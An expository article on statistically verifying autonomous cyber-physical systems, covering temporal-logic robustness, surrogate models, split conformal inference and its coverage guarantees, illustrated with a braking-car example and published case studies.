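# Bounding rare failures of autonomous systems with surrogate models and conformal inference

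## What does it mean to verify an autonomous system statistically?

Statistical verification checks an autonomous system, such as a self-driving car or an aircraft's autopilot, by simulating it many times and using the results to bound the probability that it violates a stated requirement. For example, the bound might be that the system fails in at most 1% of runs, assuming that operating conditions occur with specified frequencies. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with exhaustive verification, in which automated tools check every possible behaviour of a system. Statistical techniques cover only a 1 − ε fraction of the behaviours, where ε is a small number the engineer chooses.

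A simulator can imitate a car under any one combination of speed, road surface and traffic, but there are infinitely many combinations and each simulation takes time. Some methods therefore train a surrogate model, a fast function that predicts a simulation's result from its conditions, and then measure the prediction error. In *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020) developed such a method for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls something physical.

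### Why engineers give up on proof

Ideally, verification would cover every condition, but Krishna and Trivedi (2015) explain in *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* why no general procedure can do this. A hybrid automaton is a mathematical model that combines continuous motion, such as a car's speed falling, with abrupt switches, such as a controller going from cruising to braking. Whether such a model can ever reach a bad state is undecidable, meaning that no computer program can take any hybrid automaton and always stop with the correct answer.

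The proof uses a hybrid system to simulate a Minsky machine, a simple computer with two counters and instructions to add one to a counter, subtract one from a counter that is above zero, or halt. No program can determine, for every such machine, whether it will ever halt. Krishna and Trivedi represent a counter value c by a continuous variable equal to 1/2^c, so that adding one to the counter means halving the variable. They arrange the switches between modes so that the system reaches a mode labelled HALT exactly when the machine halts. If HALT is treated as the unsafe mode, a program that could sort all hybrid systems into safe and unsafe would also solve the halting problem.

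An engineer may object that this requires unrealistic precision, since a counter value of 40 is encoded as a variable of about one trillionth, and no physical clock or sensor is that exact. *Decisiveness of Stochastic Systems and its Application to Hybrid Models* (2020) discusses this objection but still proves undecidability for hybrid systems whose time delays follow continuous probability distributions, where no single exact timing has a positive probability. Even approximating the probability of reaching a bad state is undecidable for these systems.

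Verification algorithms do exist for some narrower classes of system. The best known of these classes is timed automata, whose only continuous variables are clocks, but a car steered by a neural network hardly fits that description. Capping every run at ten seconds avoids the halting problem, but there are still infinitely many starting conditions. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that formal tools can prove properties of small neural networks, but that networks with millions of parameters are generally too large for them. In that case, engineers treat the system as a black box, feeding in conditions and observing what comes out. Without further assumptions, no finite number of such runs can rule out a failure that lies between two of the conditions tried.

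Statistical verification estimates the probability p that a system will fail on a run whose conditions are drawn from an operating distribution D, which assigns probabilities to those conditions. A finite sample of runs can bound p, as long as one accepts a small chance that the sample was unrepresentative. Corso and colleagues note that the probabilities in D can come from expert knowledge or from data. Either way, D is an assumption, and p is defined only relative to it. The same car has different values of p in a dry July, in an icy January, and on a real road that the simulator imitates badly.

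### From conditions to a score

Write θ for the conditions of one run. In the setting of Fan and colleagues, θ bundles together everything that varies. Some of its entries stay fixed during a run, such as a sensor error. Others describe inputs that change over time, which a few numbers can also capture: a disturbance made of k straight segments takes k + 1 of them. The simulator turns θ into a trajectory, the record of positions, speeds and other signals over the run. It is deterministic, so the same θ always gives the same trajectory, and all the chance enters through the draw of θ from D. A specification is a requirement that every trajectory either meets or violates. The failure probability follows:

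p = P(the trajectory from θ violates the specification), with θ drawn from D.

Fan and colleagues ask whether p is at most ε for such a system. They also ask whether one can find a range that will contain, with probability at least 1 − ε, the margin by which the next run meets or misses its specification.

Computing a margin requires a specification that a computer can score. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced a logic for this purpose, now known as Signal Temporal Logic. Its basic statements compare a signal with a threshold, as in "the gap is at least one metre". Connectives such as "and" join these statements, and temporal operators specify when they must hold. "Always" requires a statement to hold at every moment of an interval, while "eventually" requires it to hold at one or more moments. Corso and colleagues give an example of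 each: two aircraft must always avoid being within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time, and a vehicle must eventually come within 10 feet of its goal during the next 100 seconds.

A bare verdict of "met" or "violated" throws away how close the call was. Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, and Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, put a number in its place, the robustness ρ. Four rules are enough here:

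- For "x is at least c" at a given moment, the robustness is x − c. For "x is at most c", it is c − x.
- For "A and B", it is the smaller of the two robustness values.
- For "always A", it is the smallest value that A takes over the interval.
- For "eventually A", it is the largest.

The rules nest, so one can score a long specification piece by piece, starting with the innermost parts. A trajectory meets the specification if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. *GradSTL* (2025) remarks that this can be proved by induction over the structure of the formula. A robustness of exactly zero is inconclusive.

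### A car brakes for an obstacle

In an invented example, a car brakes in a straight line for a stationary obstacle, and θ has three entries: the starting gap, the starting speed and the friction of the road. One run starts 26 metres from the obstacle at 15 metres per second, on a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.5. Taking gravity as 10 metres per second squared, the car slows by 5 metres per second every second and stops after three seconds. The specification is "always, the gap is at least 1 metre, and eventually, the speed is at most 0.5 metres per second", both over those three seconds.

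| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Gap − 1 | Speed (m/s) | 0.5 − speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 25 | 15 | −14.5 |
| 1 | 13.5 | 12.5 | 10 | −9.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 | −4.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The robustness of the "always" part is the smallest entry in the third column, 2.5. The robustness of the "eventually" part is the largest entry in the last column, 0.5. "And" means taking the smaller of the two, so the robustness of the whole run is 0.5. This is a little odd, because it compares metres with metres per second. Corso and colleagues list differences of scale as a known problem with robustness, and rescaling the signals helps only if their ranges are known beforehand.

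Dropping the requirement on speed avoids the problem. Robustness is then the smallest gap minus one metre, and in this run it is 2.5 metres. The simulation lets the car pass through the obstacle, so a negative gap measures how far it overshot. On a slicker road, with friction 0.4 and everything else unchanged, the car needs 28.1 metres to stop, and its robustness is about −3.1 metres. Robustness is zero at a friction of 0.45, where the car stops exactly one metre short of the obstacle.

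With constant deceleration, a textbook formula gives all of this without a simulator. A realistic simulation would include brake delay, tyre behaviour and a perception system that may detect the obstacle late, and the only way to find ρ for a given θ would be to run it.

### Whether, how often, and where

People who talk about testing such a car often confuse three questions: whether it can fail, how often it fails, and in which conditions it fails.

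A single failed run settles the first question, and searching for one is called falsification. In the braking example, the search would probably succeed at once by trying a short gap, a high speed and an icy road. We would learn nothing about p from that failure, because such a combination may have almost no probability under D. An unsuccessful search would not prove that the car is safe either. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) adds that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or most severe one, and leave the others unexplored.

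The second and third questions can also have different answers. If the gap is fixed at 26 metres and the speed at 15 metres per second, only friction varies, and D puts a probability of 2% on friction below 0.45, then p is 0.02. That may be tolerable for a prototype, but the car fails every time friction is below 0.45. A driver on a frozen bridge would care about the region of failure and very little about the average.

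*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that work on failure probability can serve several purposes at once, because a method that estimates the distribution of failures also finds individual failures and can identify the most likely one. Counting failures doesn't estimate this distribution, so it gives only their frequency and whichever failures occurred in the sample.

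Counting failures is nevertheless a long-established way to estimate how often a system fails, known as statistical model checking. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) describes it as Monte Carlo simulation for formal models. The user draws runs at random, calculates the share that have the property of interest, and puts a confidence interval around that share. If 20 out of 1,000 braking runs fail, the estimated failure probability p is 2%, and a standard 95% interval (the Clopper–Pearson interval) runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%. The 95% means that if someone repeated the whole procedure many times, the interval would miss the true p in at most 5% of the repetitions, on average. *SMC-ES* (2026) uses a variant that searches for counterexamples. If the search finishes without finding one, the user can conclude with confidence 1 − δ that p is below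 a threshold chosen in advance.

Statistical model checking needs no knowledge of the system's internals, and the number of states does not affect the method. However, it can require many runs. *Probabilistic Verification for Modular Network-on-Chip Systems* (2025) puts the number at hundreds of thousands for some models with rare events. In its basic form, the method also discards information, since a car that stops 40 metres short and a car that stops 1.01 metres short both count as one success. Budde and colleagues recover some of this information by extending the technique to quantiles and other summaries of a numerical outcome, but a summary over the whole of D still does not give the outcome for a particular gap, speed and friction that nobody simulated.

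### What a surrogate adds

A surrogate model is a function ρ̂ that takes θ and returns a predicted robustness, and evaluating it takes very little computation. To build one, an engineer simulates the car under a few hundred sampled conditions, computes ρ for each, and fits ρ̂ to the pairs of θ and ρ by regression. The engineer can then predict the robustness at any θ without running another simulation. Fan and colleagues use three kinds of regression.

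Polynomial regression predicts robustness from a weighted sum of the conditions, their squares and their products. With three conditions and degree 2, the highest degree that Fan and colleagues allow, there are ten coefficients to fit. The method is quick, but a few outlying runs can distort the whole fitted surface. It would also fit the braking car poorly, because stopping distance grows with the inverse of friction. That curve steepens sharply as the road gets slippery, so a quadratic would fit worst on slippery roads, where the failures occur.

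A neural network passes the conditions through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. Training adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the prediction error on the training runs. The network can approximate almost any function, including 1/friction. A standard network returns a single number, which doesn't show whether any of the training simulations had similar conditions.

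A Gaussian process supplies that sign. It treats the unknown robustness function as random and starts from a kernel k(θ, θ′), a formula for how strongly the robustness at θ should vary together with the robustness at θ′. Nearby conditions usually get a high value and distant ones a low value. Let y be the list of robustness values simulated so far, K the table of kernel values between all pairs of simulated conditions, and k(θ) the list of kernel values between a new θ and each simulated one. The prediction and its variance are

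mean(θ) = k(θ)ᵀ K⁻¹ y

variance(θ) = k(θ, θ) − k(θ)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(θ).

The mean is a weighted combination of the simulated results, with more weight on results from conditions closely related to θ. The variance is the prior variance k(θ, θ) minus the reduction in uncertainty from the simulations. It is zero at conditions already simulated and increases with distance from them.

Suppose that the only simulation so far is the run at friction 0.5, with robustness 2.5 metres, that the prior standard deviation is 4 metres, and that the kernel implies a correlation of 0.6 between friction 0.5 and friction 0.4. At friction 0.4, the surrogate then predicts a mean of 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 metres with a standard deviation of 4 × √(1 − 0.6²) = 3.2 metres. The mean indicates a safe stop, but the true value is −3.1 metres, so the car runs through the obstacle. The true value is still only about 1.4 standard deviations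 below the mean. If the engineer had chosen a smoother kernel, with a correlation of 0.95, the mean would be 2.4 metres and the standard deviation 1.2 metres, which would put the true value more than four standard deviations away. A Gaussian process's uncertainty estimate is therefore only as reliable as the engineer's guess at the kernel.

The other surrogates can't be trusted without a known limit on their error either. Regression makes errors small on the runs used for training, but a flexible model can match every one of those runs exactly and still be badly wrong between them. If |ρ(θ) − ρ̂(θ)| ≤ d held for every possible θ, then a surrogate that stayed above d everywhere would prove the car safe. Fan and colleagues consider such a d hard to obtain in general, so they only require the inequality to hold with probability at least 1 − ε when θ is drawn from D. Conformal inference uses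 the surrogate's errors on simulation runs kept out of its training to compute a d that meets this weaker requirement.

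## How does conformal inference turn prediction errors into a guarantee?

Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik introduced conformal inference, also known as conformal prediction, in 1998. In the full version, the user retrains the model for every candidate value of the new result and keeps the values that are consistent with the earlier data. If the surrogate is a neural network, a single prediction could take thousands of training runs. In *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016), Lei, G'Sell and colleagues analysed split conformal inference, which takes much less computation because the user trains the model only once.

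### From errors to a half-width

The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw conditions θ from the operating distribution D, simulate each one and compute its robustness ρ(θ). Set n of these runs aside at random as calibration runs.
2. Train the surrogate ρ̂ on the other runs.
3. For each calibration run, compute a nonconformity score, here the absolute error |ρ(θ) − ρ̂(θ)|.
4. Sort the n scores and let d be the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−ε)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up.
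5. For a new θ, predict that the robustness lies between ρ̂(θ) − d and ρ̂(θ) + d.

If the new θ also comes from D, this range contains the true robustness with probability at least 1 − ε.

Suppose the engineer with the braking car has 250 simulated runs, trains on 200 of them and calibrates on the other 50, with ε = 0.05. Then (n+1)(1−ε) is 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, which rounds up to k = 49, so d is the second-largest error. If the two largest errors are 1.8 and 3.4 metres, d is 1.8 metres. For a gap of 26 metres, a speed of 15 metres per second and a friction of 0.5, suppose the surrogate predicts a robustness of 3.1 metres. The interval then runs from 1.3 to 4.9 metres and contains the simulated value, 2.5 metres. The surrogate-based method uses intervals like this one, which lie entirely above zero, to label regions of conditions safe.

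Lei and colleagues warn that an interval built from errors on the training runs can contain the true value far less often than intended, because those errors tend to be too small. Holding back some of the 250 runs avoids the problem but leaves fewer for training. The split need not be even, and Lei and colleagues suggest giving training the larger share when the model is complicated. They advise against splitting the data several times and keeping only the overlap of the resulting intervals. To preserve the guarantee with N splits, each interval has to use ε/N instead of ε, and under fairly general conditions the overlap is wider than the interval from a single split once there is enough data.

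### The ranking argument

The proof needs nothing more advanced than counting. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and S the still unknown score of the new run, and assume for now that no two scores are equal. We then sort all n+1 scores from smallest to largest and consider the position of S.

The calibration runs and the new run are independent draws from the same D, so they are exchangeable, which means reordering them would not change their joint probability. The surrogate was trained on other runs, so it is a fixed function here, and applying it to exchangeable runs gives exchangeable scores. S is therefore equally likely to have any of the n+1 ranks among the scores.

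S is at most d exactly when it takes one of the first k places, since that is when fewer than k calibration scores lie below it. This gives

P(S ≤ d) = k/(n+1) ≥ 1 − ε,

where the inequality holds because k was rounded up from (n+1)(1−ε). If some scores are equal, the probability can only be higher. Without ties, it is also less than 1 − ε + 1/(n+1), so the interval is not much more cautious than the engineer asked for.

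The argument uses only the order of the scores, not their size, so the errors can follow any distribution, including one with a few very large values. The surrogate doesn't have to be accurate either. One that returned zero for every θ would still satisfy the guarantee, but d would be about as large as the robustness values and the interval would be useless. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) similarly notes that the guarantee holds even when the scores are pure noise, but that the usefulness of the predictions depends mainly on the choice of score.

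The guarantee depends on exchangeability. If the new run comes from a real road that the simulator imitates badly, its error may tend to be larger than the calibration errors, and it is no longer equally likely to take each rank among them. The same problem arises if the engineer deliberately calibrates on a larger share of icy roads than D contains, although weighted conformal inference can correct for that when the importance weights are known.

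Lindemann and colleagues tested the guarantee on a simulated robot that has to reach two places whose positions it knows only from noisy sensors. They repeated the experiment 500 times with ε = 0.05, each time drawing new calibration data and one new measurement. The error stayed within the bound in 96.3% of repetitions with n = 100, 94.7% with n = 500 and 95.7% with n = 1,000. Over 500 repetitions, chance typically moves the percentage by about one point, so all three results are consistent with the guaranteed 95%.

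### The smallest useful calibration set

With 18 calibration runs and ε = 0.05, the formula gives k = ⌈19 × 0.95⌉ = 19, but there is no 19th-smallest score among 18, so the rule sets d to infinity. The new score has a one in 19 chance, or 5.3%, of being the largest of all, and the calibration runs give no indication of how large it might be in that case. No finite d taken from the 18 scores could therefore keep the probability of a miss down to 5% for every possible distribution.

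To get a finite d, the engineer needs k ≤ n, which means (n+1)(1−ε) ≤ n, or

n ≥ 1/ε − 1.

The minimum number of calibration runs is 19 for ε = 0.05, 99 for ε = 0.01, and 999,999 for a miscoverage level of one in a million. With exactly the minimum number, d is the largest calibration error, so the worst-predicted run alone determines the width of every interval.

### One calibration set can be unlucky

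The ranking argument gives marginal coverage, a probability averaged over the random draws of both the calibration runs and the new run. But an engineer usually calibrates once and then uses the same d for every later prediction. The relevant quantity is then calibration-conditional coverage, the share of future runs whose error is at most that d.

That share varies from one calibration set to another. Let F(s) be the probability that a new score is at most s. If there are no ties, the values F(S₁), …, F(Sₙ) are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The coverage that d delivers is F(d), so it is the k-th smallest of n evenly spread random numbers. Such a number follows a standard distribution:

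coverage, given the calibration runs ~ Beta(k, n+1−k).

The Beta distribution's mean is k/(n+1), which matches the ranking argument. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also covers ties, where the chance of reaching any given coverage level is at least as high as the Beta distribution implies.

For the braking car, n = 50 and k = 49, so average coverage is 49/51, or about 96%. Coverage falls below 95% if at most one of the 50 calibration errors lies above the true 95th percentile of the errors. The probability of this is

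0.95⁵⁰ + 50 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴⁹ ≈ 0.077 + 0.202 ≈ 0.28.

About 28% of calibration sets therefore deliver less than the 95% that the engineer asked for, even though the marginal guarantee is perfectly true.

Calibration sets of this size do occur in practice. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) designed an alarm to warn a test pilot a quarter of a second before the aircraft exceeds a limit on sideways acceleration. They set its threshold with the same formula for k, using 50 simulated unsafe flights. They repeated this with ten different sets of 50 and tested the alarm on 500 flights. The average share of unsafe flights without a timely warning stayed below the chosen ε, except in one alternative design, where it was slightly above. Feldman and colleagues attribute this to averaging over a limited number of calibrations, though a pilot would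 rely on just one.

*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) argues that the average is a poor guide in this situation. The paper deals with surrogate models for aeronautics, where an engineer may need a separate error bound for each part of an aircraft and have only a few computationally intensive simulations for some of them. It proposes guaranteeing, with a stated probability, the coverage of the single predictor the engineer has.

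Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, had already derived the rule needed for this. Let δ be the accepted chance of an unlucky calibration set. Coverage falls below 1 − ε only if at most n − k calibration scores exceed the true 1 − ε quantile, and the number that exceed it follows a binomial distribution. The engineer therefore chooses the smallest k for which

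P(Binomial(n, ε) ≤ n − k) ≤ δ.

The table applies this to ε = 0.05.

| Calibration runs n | Usual k | Average coverage | Chance that coverage is below 95% | k needed for δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19 | 95.0% | 38% | none |
| 50 | 49 | 96.1% | 28% | none |
| 59 | 57 | 95.0% | 43% | 59 |
| 100 | 96 | 95.0% | 44% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 951 | 95.0% | 48% | 962 |

The chance of a shortfall, in the fourth column, does not shrink as n grows, because with the usual k, coverage is centred close to 95% and falls below that level almost half the time. But the shortfalls become much smaller, as the standard deviation of coverage falls from 2.7 percentage points for n = 50 to 0.7 points for n = 1,000. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration runs for most purposes, and note that for ε = 0.1 this typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%.

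For δ = 0.05, the guarantee needs at least 59 calibration errors. Even if d is the largest of them, coverage falls short when all n calibration errors lie below the true 95th percentile. This happens with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59.

Vovk also gives a simpler rule based on Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average can stray from its expected value. The rule replaces ε in the usual formula with ε − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For ε = δ = 0.05, it gives a finite answer only with more than 599 runs, and with 1,000 runs it gives k = 990, compared with 962 for the binomial rule. A computer can evaluate the binomial rule almost instantly, so there is little reason to accept the simpler rule's wider intervals.

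With 50 runs, the engineer can't reach δ = 0.05. Taking k = 50 achieves δ = 0.1, because it lowers the chance of a shortfall from 28% to 7.7%, but it also raises the half-width d from 1.8 to 3.4 metres. At friction 0.5 the interval runs from −0.3 to 6.5 metres, so it no longer excludes a failure.

### No guarantee for one particular condition

Marginal and calibration-conditional coverage both average over the conditions in D, so neither guarantees that the prediction holds for a particular speed on a particular icy road. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example with two groups. If 90% of people belong to group A and their intervals are always right, while the other 10% belong to group B and their intervals are always wrong, overall coverage is exactly 90%. In the braking example, the interval could likewise fail on every icy road if ice made up less than 5% of D.

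With a deterministic simulator, once the surrogate and d are fixed, the interval at a given θ either always contains ρ(θ) or never does. The 95% describes how often we encounter a θ whose interval contains ρ(θ).

Per-condition coverage would require the interval to contain the true robustness with probability at least 1 − ε at every θ, except possibly on a set of probability zero. Vovk proves that no method can do this usefully without further assumptions when conditions vary continuously. Suppose the car's controller has a bug that appears only when friction lies in a tiny band around 0.43, and that this band has a probability of one in a million under D. With 250 runs, there is a 99.975% chance that none falls in the band. The data, and so the interval, would almost always be the same with and without the bug. To contain the true robustness in the band with 95% probability, the interval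 would already have to include the buggy result. Since the bug could produce any robustness, the interval would have to be infinitely long, and the same reasoning applies around almost every other value of friction.

A natural compromise would be to ignore very small bands and require coverage of at least 1 − ε only within every group of conditions whose probability is at least some minimum g. A crude way to meet this requirement is to run the ordinary method with εg in place of ε. If misses have a total probability of at most εg, then even if they all fall in one group of probability g, the miss rate in that group is at most ε. For ε = 0.05 and g = 0.1, this means 99.5% coverage overall, which requires at least 199 calibration runs instead of 19 and usually gives much wider intervals. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) prove in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*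 that no method can do essentially better on average interval length if it has to work for every distribution and every such group.

Without extra assumptions, a weaker guarantee is still possible for individual conditions. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, applies Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average. The probability of a miss at each θ, taken over the draw of the calibration runs, averages at most ε over D, so the conditions where it exceeds ε/g have a total probability of at most g. With ε = 0.05, coverage is at least 90% for at least half of the conditions, weighted by D, and at least 50% for nine-tenths of them. Extending the guarantee to 95% of the conditions lowers the bound to zero, which gives no information. The bound therefore guarantees nothing about the rare conditions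 that matter most in a search for failures.

If the engineer chooses a few groups in advance, such as dry, wet and icy roads, and calibrates separately within each, the ordinary guarantee holds for each group, as Vovk shows. Each group needs at least 19 calibration runs for ε = 0.05. If icy roads make up 2% of D, it would take about 950 random draws to get 19 of them, but with a simulator the engineer can sample directly from D restricted to icy roads. The guarantee is still an average over each group, so the frozen bridge is averaged with every other icy road.

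Lei and colleagues show that coverage approaches 1 − ε for nearly every condition as the data grow, under two stronger assumptions: the surrogate converges to the true relationship, and the remaining errors have the same distribution under all conditions. This result describes only the limit, so an engineer with 250 runs can't tell how close the coverage is to 1 − ε.

### Wider intervals where the surrogate is worse

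The basic method gives every interval the same half-width d, even though a surrogate may be accurate on dry roads and poor on slippery ones. A different nonconformity score can let the width vary with conditions. The same proof still holds, because the ranking argument works for any score that the engineer fixes before looking at the calibration runs.

Scaled scores divide each error by a positive number u(θ) that estimates how large the error is likely to be:

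score = |ρ(θ) − ρ̂(θ)| / u(θ).

If q is the k-th smallest of these scores, the interval is ρ̂(θ) ± q·u(θ). Angelopoulos and Bates list several choices for u, including a probabilistic model's standard deviation, a second model trained to predict the size of the error, and the spread of predictions from several separately trained models. They caution that models of the error are often poor in practice. A poor u makes the intervals too wide for some θ and too narrow for others, but their marginal coverage is still at least 1 − ε.

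A Gaussian process provides its own u, and calibration corrects it if the engineer chose a poor kernel. In the earlier example with one simulated run at friction 0.5, the true robustness at friction 0.4 was about 1.4 standard deviations from the prediction under one kernel and 4.4 under a smoother one. If errors like the 4.4 were common among the calibration runs, q would be around 4 or more, and the intervals would widen accordingly.

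For the braking car, the gap is 26 metres and the speed is 15 metres per second throughout. Suppose that u is 0.2 metres at friction 0.8, 0.6 metres at friction 0.5 and 1.5 metres at friction 0.4, and that the 49th-smallest scaled score is 2. All values in the table except friction are in metres.

| Friction | True robustness | Prediction | Interval with d = 1.8 | Interval with scaled scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
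| 0.8 | 10.9 | 10.8 | 9.0 to 12.6 | 10.4 to 11.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 1.3 to 4.9 | 1.9 to 4.3 |
| 0.4 | −3.1 | −0.6 | −2.4 to 1.2 | −3.6 to 2.4 |

The fixed half-width is larger than necessary on the dry road and too small on the slippery one, where the interval misses the true value. With scaled scores, the dry-road interval shrinks to less than a quarter of its former width, and the slippery-road interval grows enough to contain the true value. This improvement at friction 0.4 was not guaranteed. It happened because u was a good estimate there.

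Conformalized quantile regression starts from two fitted curves instead of one. The lower curve, lo(θ), estimates a value that the robustness falls below with probability ε/2, and the upper curve, hi(θ), one that it exceeds with probability ε/2. A model can learn such curves through a lopsided penalty. To fit the 97.5% curve, training charges 0.975 for each metre by which the curve is too low and 0.025 for each metre by which it is too high, so the curve rises until only about 2.5% of the training results lie above it. The score measures how far a result falls outside the band between the curves:

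score = max(lo(θ) − ρ(θ), ρ(θ) − hi(θ)).

The score is negative for a result inside the band. q is again the k-th smallest score, and the final interval runs from lo(θ) − q to hi(θ) + q. If the fitted band was too narrow, q is positive and widens it, and if the band was too wide, q is negative and narrows it. For example, if the band at friction 0.4 runs from −3.0 to 1.5 metres and q is 0.3, the final interval runs from −3.3 to 1.8 metres.

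A deterministic simulator gives the same robustness every time it runs at a given θ, so the two curves have no spread to capture. A very flexible model could pass both curves through every training result, leaving a band with almost no width. Calibration would then add nearly the same margin everywhere, as in the basic method. For the band's width to vary usefully with θ, the model must be less flexible or leave out some of the conditions.

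Angelopoulos and Bates prefer quantile regression to scaled scores where possible because it estimates the required quantiles directly and, they say, usually works better in practice. Quantile regression did less well in Colombo's tests, which used ε = 0.05 and ten random splits of each dataset. The basic method, scaled scores and quantile regression all came close to 95% coverage. On data about crime in American communities, scaled scores made the intervals 15% narrower on average than the basic method did, while quantile regression made them 6% wider. On aerofoil noise measurements, scaled scores made almost no difference and quantile regression made the intervals 48% wider. Colombo also estimated how much coverage varied between conditions, and the differences between the three methods were small compared with the variation between random splits. An engineer should therefore compare the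 scores on spare training runs and choose one before using the calibration set.

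## How does the surrogate-based method certify regions of operating conditions?

A conformal interval covers one new run drawn from D, but an engineer often wants to know the range of speeds and road surfaces over which a car can operate. *Statistical Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, a conference paper by Qin, Xia and colleagues (2022), extends the interval from a single run to a whole region of conditions and labels each region safe, unsafe or unknown. *Statistical Verification using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Qin, Xia and colleagues, 2024) adds a comparison with measures of financial risk.

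### From one run to a region

For a region S, such as all friction values between 0.5 and 0.8, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw m conditions from D restricted to S, simulate each one and compute its robustness.
2. Train a surrogate on half of these runs and compute the half-width d from the errors on the other half, so that n = m/2.
3. Find the surrogate's smallest and largest predictions anywhere in S, v_min and v_max.
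4. Label S safe if v_min − d is above zero, unsafe if v_max + d is below zero, and unknown otherwise.

For every θ in S, the interval ρ̂(θ) ± d lies inside the range from v_min − d to v_max + d, so this range also contains the robustness of a new run from S with probability at least 1 − ε. If the whole range is positive, the run meets its specification with at least that probability. Up to a fraction ε of the runs in a "safe" region can therefore still fail, and the region may contain a small patch where every run fails. In an "unsafe" region, at least a fraction 1 − ε of the runs fail.

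Step 3 is an optimisation problem. If the optimiser stops at a local minimum instead of the global one, v_min will be too high and an unsafe region could appear safe. Fan and colleagues note that an estimate known to lie below the true minimum preserves the guarantee and only widens the range.

If a region is unknown, the algorithm splits it into smaller regions and returns to step 1 for each, with new simulations. It stops splitting a region and leaves it unknown once the region's width along every parameter is below a fraction the user chooses.

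The braking car example uses a fixed gap of 26 metres and a fixed speed of 15 metres per second, with friction varying evenly from 0.2 to 0.8. The surrogate in each region is the best-fitting straight line, and d is the 95th percentile of its errors. All values except friction are in metres.

| Friction | Predictions | d | Range for the region | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.8 | −18.5 to 16.5 | 7.2 | −25.7 to 23.7 | unknown |
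| 0.2 to 0.5 | −24.9 to 6.2 | 4.0 | −28.9 to 10.2 | unknown |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 3.2 to 11.5 | 0.5 | 2.7 to 12.0 | safe |
| 0.2 to 0.35 | −28.7 to −5.3 | 1.8 | −30.5 to −3.5 | unsafe |
| 0.35 to 0.5 | −6.5 to 3.0 | 0.5 | −7.0 to 3.5 | unknown |

A straight line fits the curve well over a short range of friction but badly over the full range. Cutting a region therefore reduces both the spread of the predictions and d. Robustness crosses zero at a friction of 0.45, so a piece next to 0.45 will stay unknown no matter how many times the algorithm cuts the last region.

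### Where to cut

The naive version picks one parameter at random and halves the region along it. This can waste simulations, because the cut may fall far from any boundary between safe and unsafe conditions.

The guided version splits a region at the point where a Gaussian process has the greatest variance. It cuts along every parameter at once, so the new regions all share that point as a corner. With two parameters, this produces four regions. Fan and colleagues also tried a "root split", which cuts where the predicted mean minus one standard deviation is close to zero, since low robustness is likely there.

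The kernel in these experiments is the sum of a dot product, σ₀² + θ·θ′, and a white-noise term. Away from the simulated points, this makes the prediction a linear function of the conditions, like the straight lines in the braking example. The extremes over a box-shaped region then lie at its corners, so v_min and v_max are easy to find. But the variance also peaks at a corner under this kernel, and a cut through a corner does not divide the region. An implementation therefore has to search for its cutting point inside the region.

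### What the experiments found

All experiments used ε = 0.05. They ran 100 simulations per region, except in the artificial pancreas study, which ran 10 per region. The percentages below are shares of the volume of the parameter space, which equal probabilities under D only if D is uniform.

| Case study | Requirement | Safe | Unsafe | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | reach the goal within 10 seconds | 88.72% | 11.28% | 0% |
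| Lane keeping, bounds | heading error stays within 0.4 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Lane keeping, settling | sideways error stays within 0.025 from second 2 | 77.23% | 21.97% | 0.80% |
| F-16 level flight | angle of attack stays at or below 35° | 67.18% | 32.81% | 0% |
| F-16 pull-up | pitch rate stays at or below 120° per second | 43.52% | 56.09% | 0.40% |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | altitude stays at or above zero | 3.91% | 96.09% | 0% |
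| Artificial pancreas, two meals | blood glucose stays at or below 155 | 45.45% | 54.55% | 0% |

The mountain car is a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to roll backwards to gain enough momentum to climb a hill. Its starting position and velocity vary. The guided version explored 364 regions and the naive version 457, while the root split did worst, with 481. At 100 simulations per region, the guided version needed 36,400 simulations and the naive one 45,700. All three versions labelled about 89% of the space safe. Qin and colleagues report similar savings in the other case studies but don't give the figures.

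For comparison, 36,400 plain random runs would estimate a failure probability near 11% to within about 0.3 percentage points, but would not map the starting positions and velocities to avoid.

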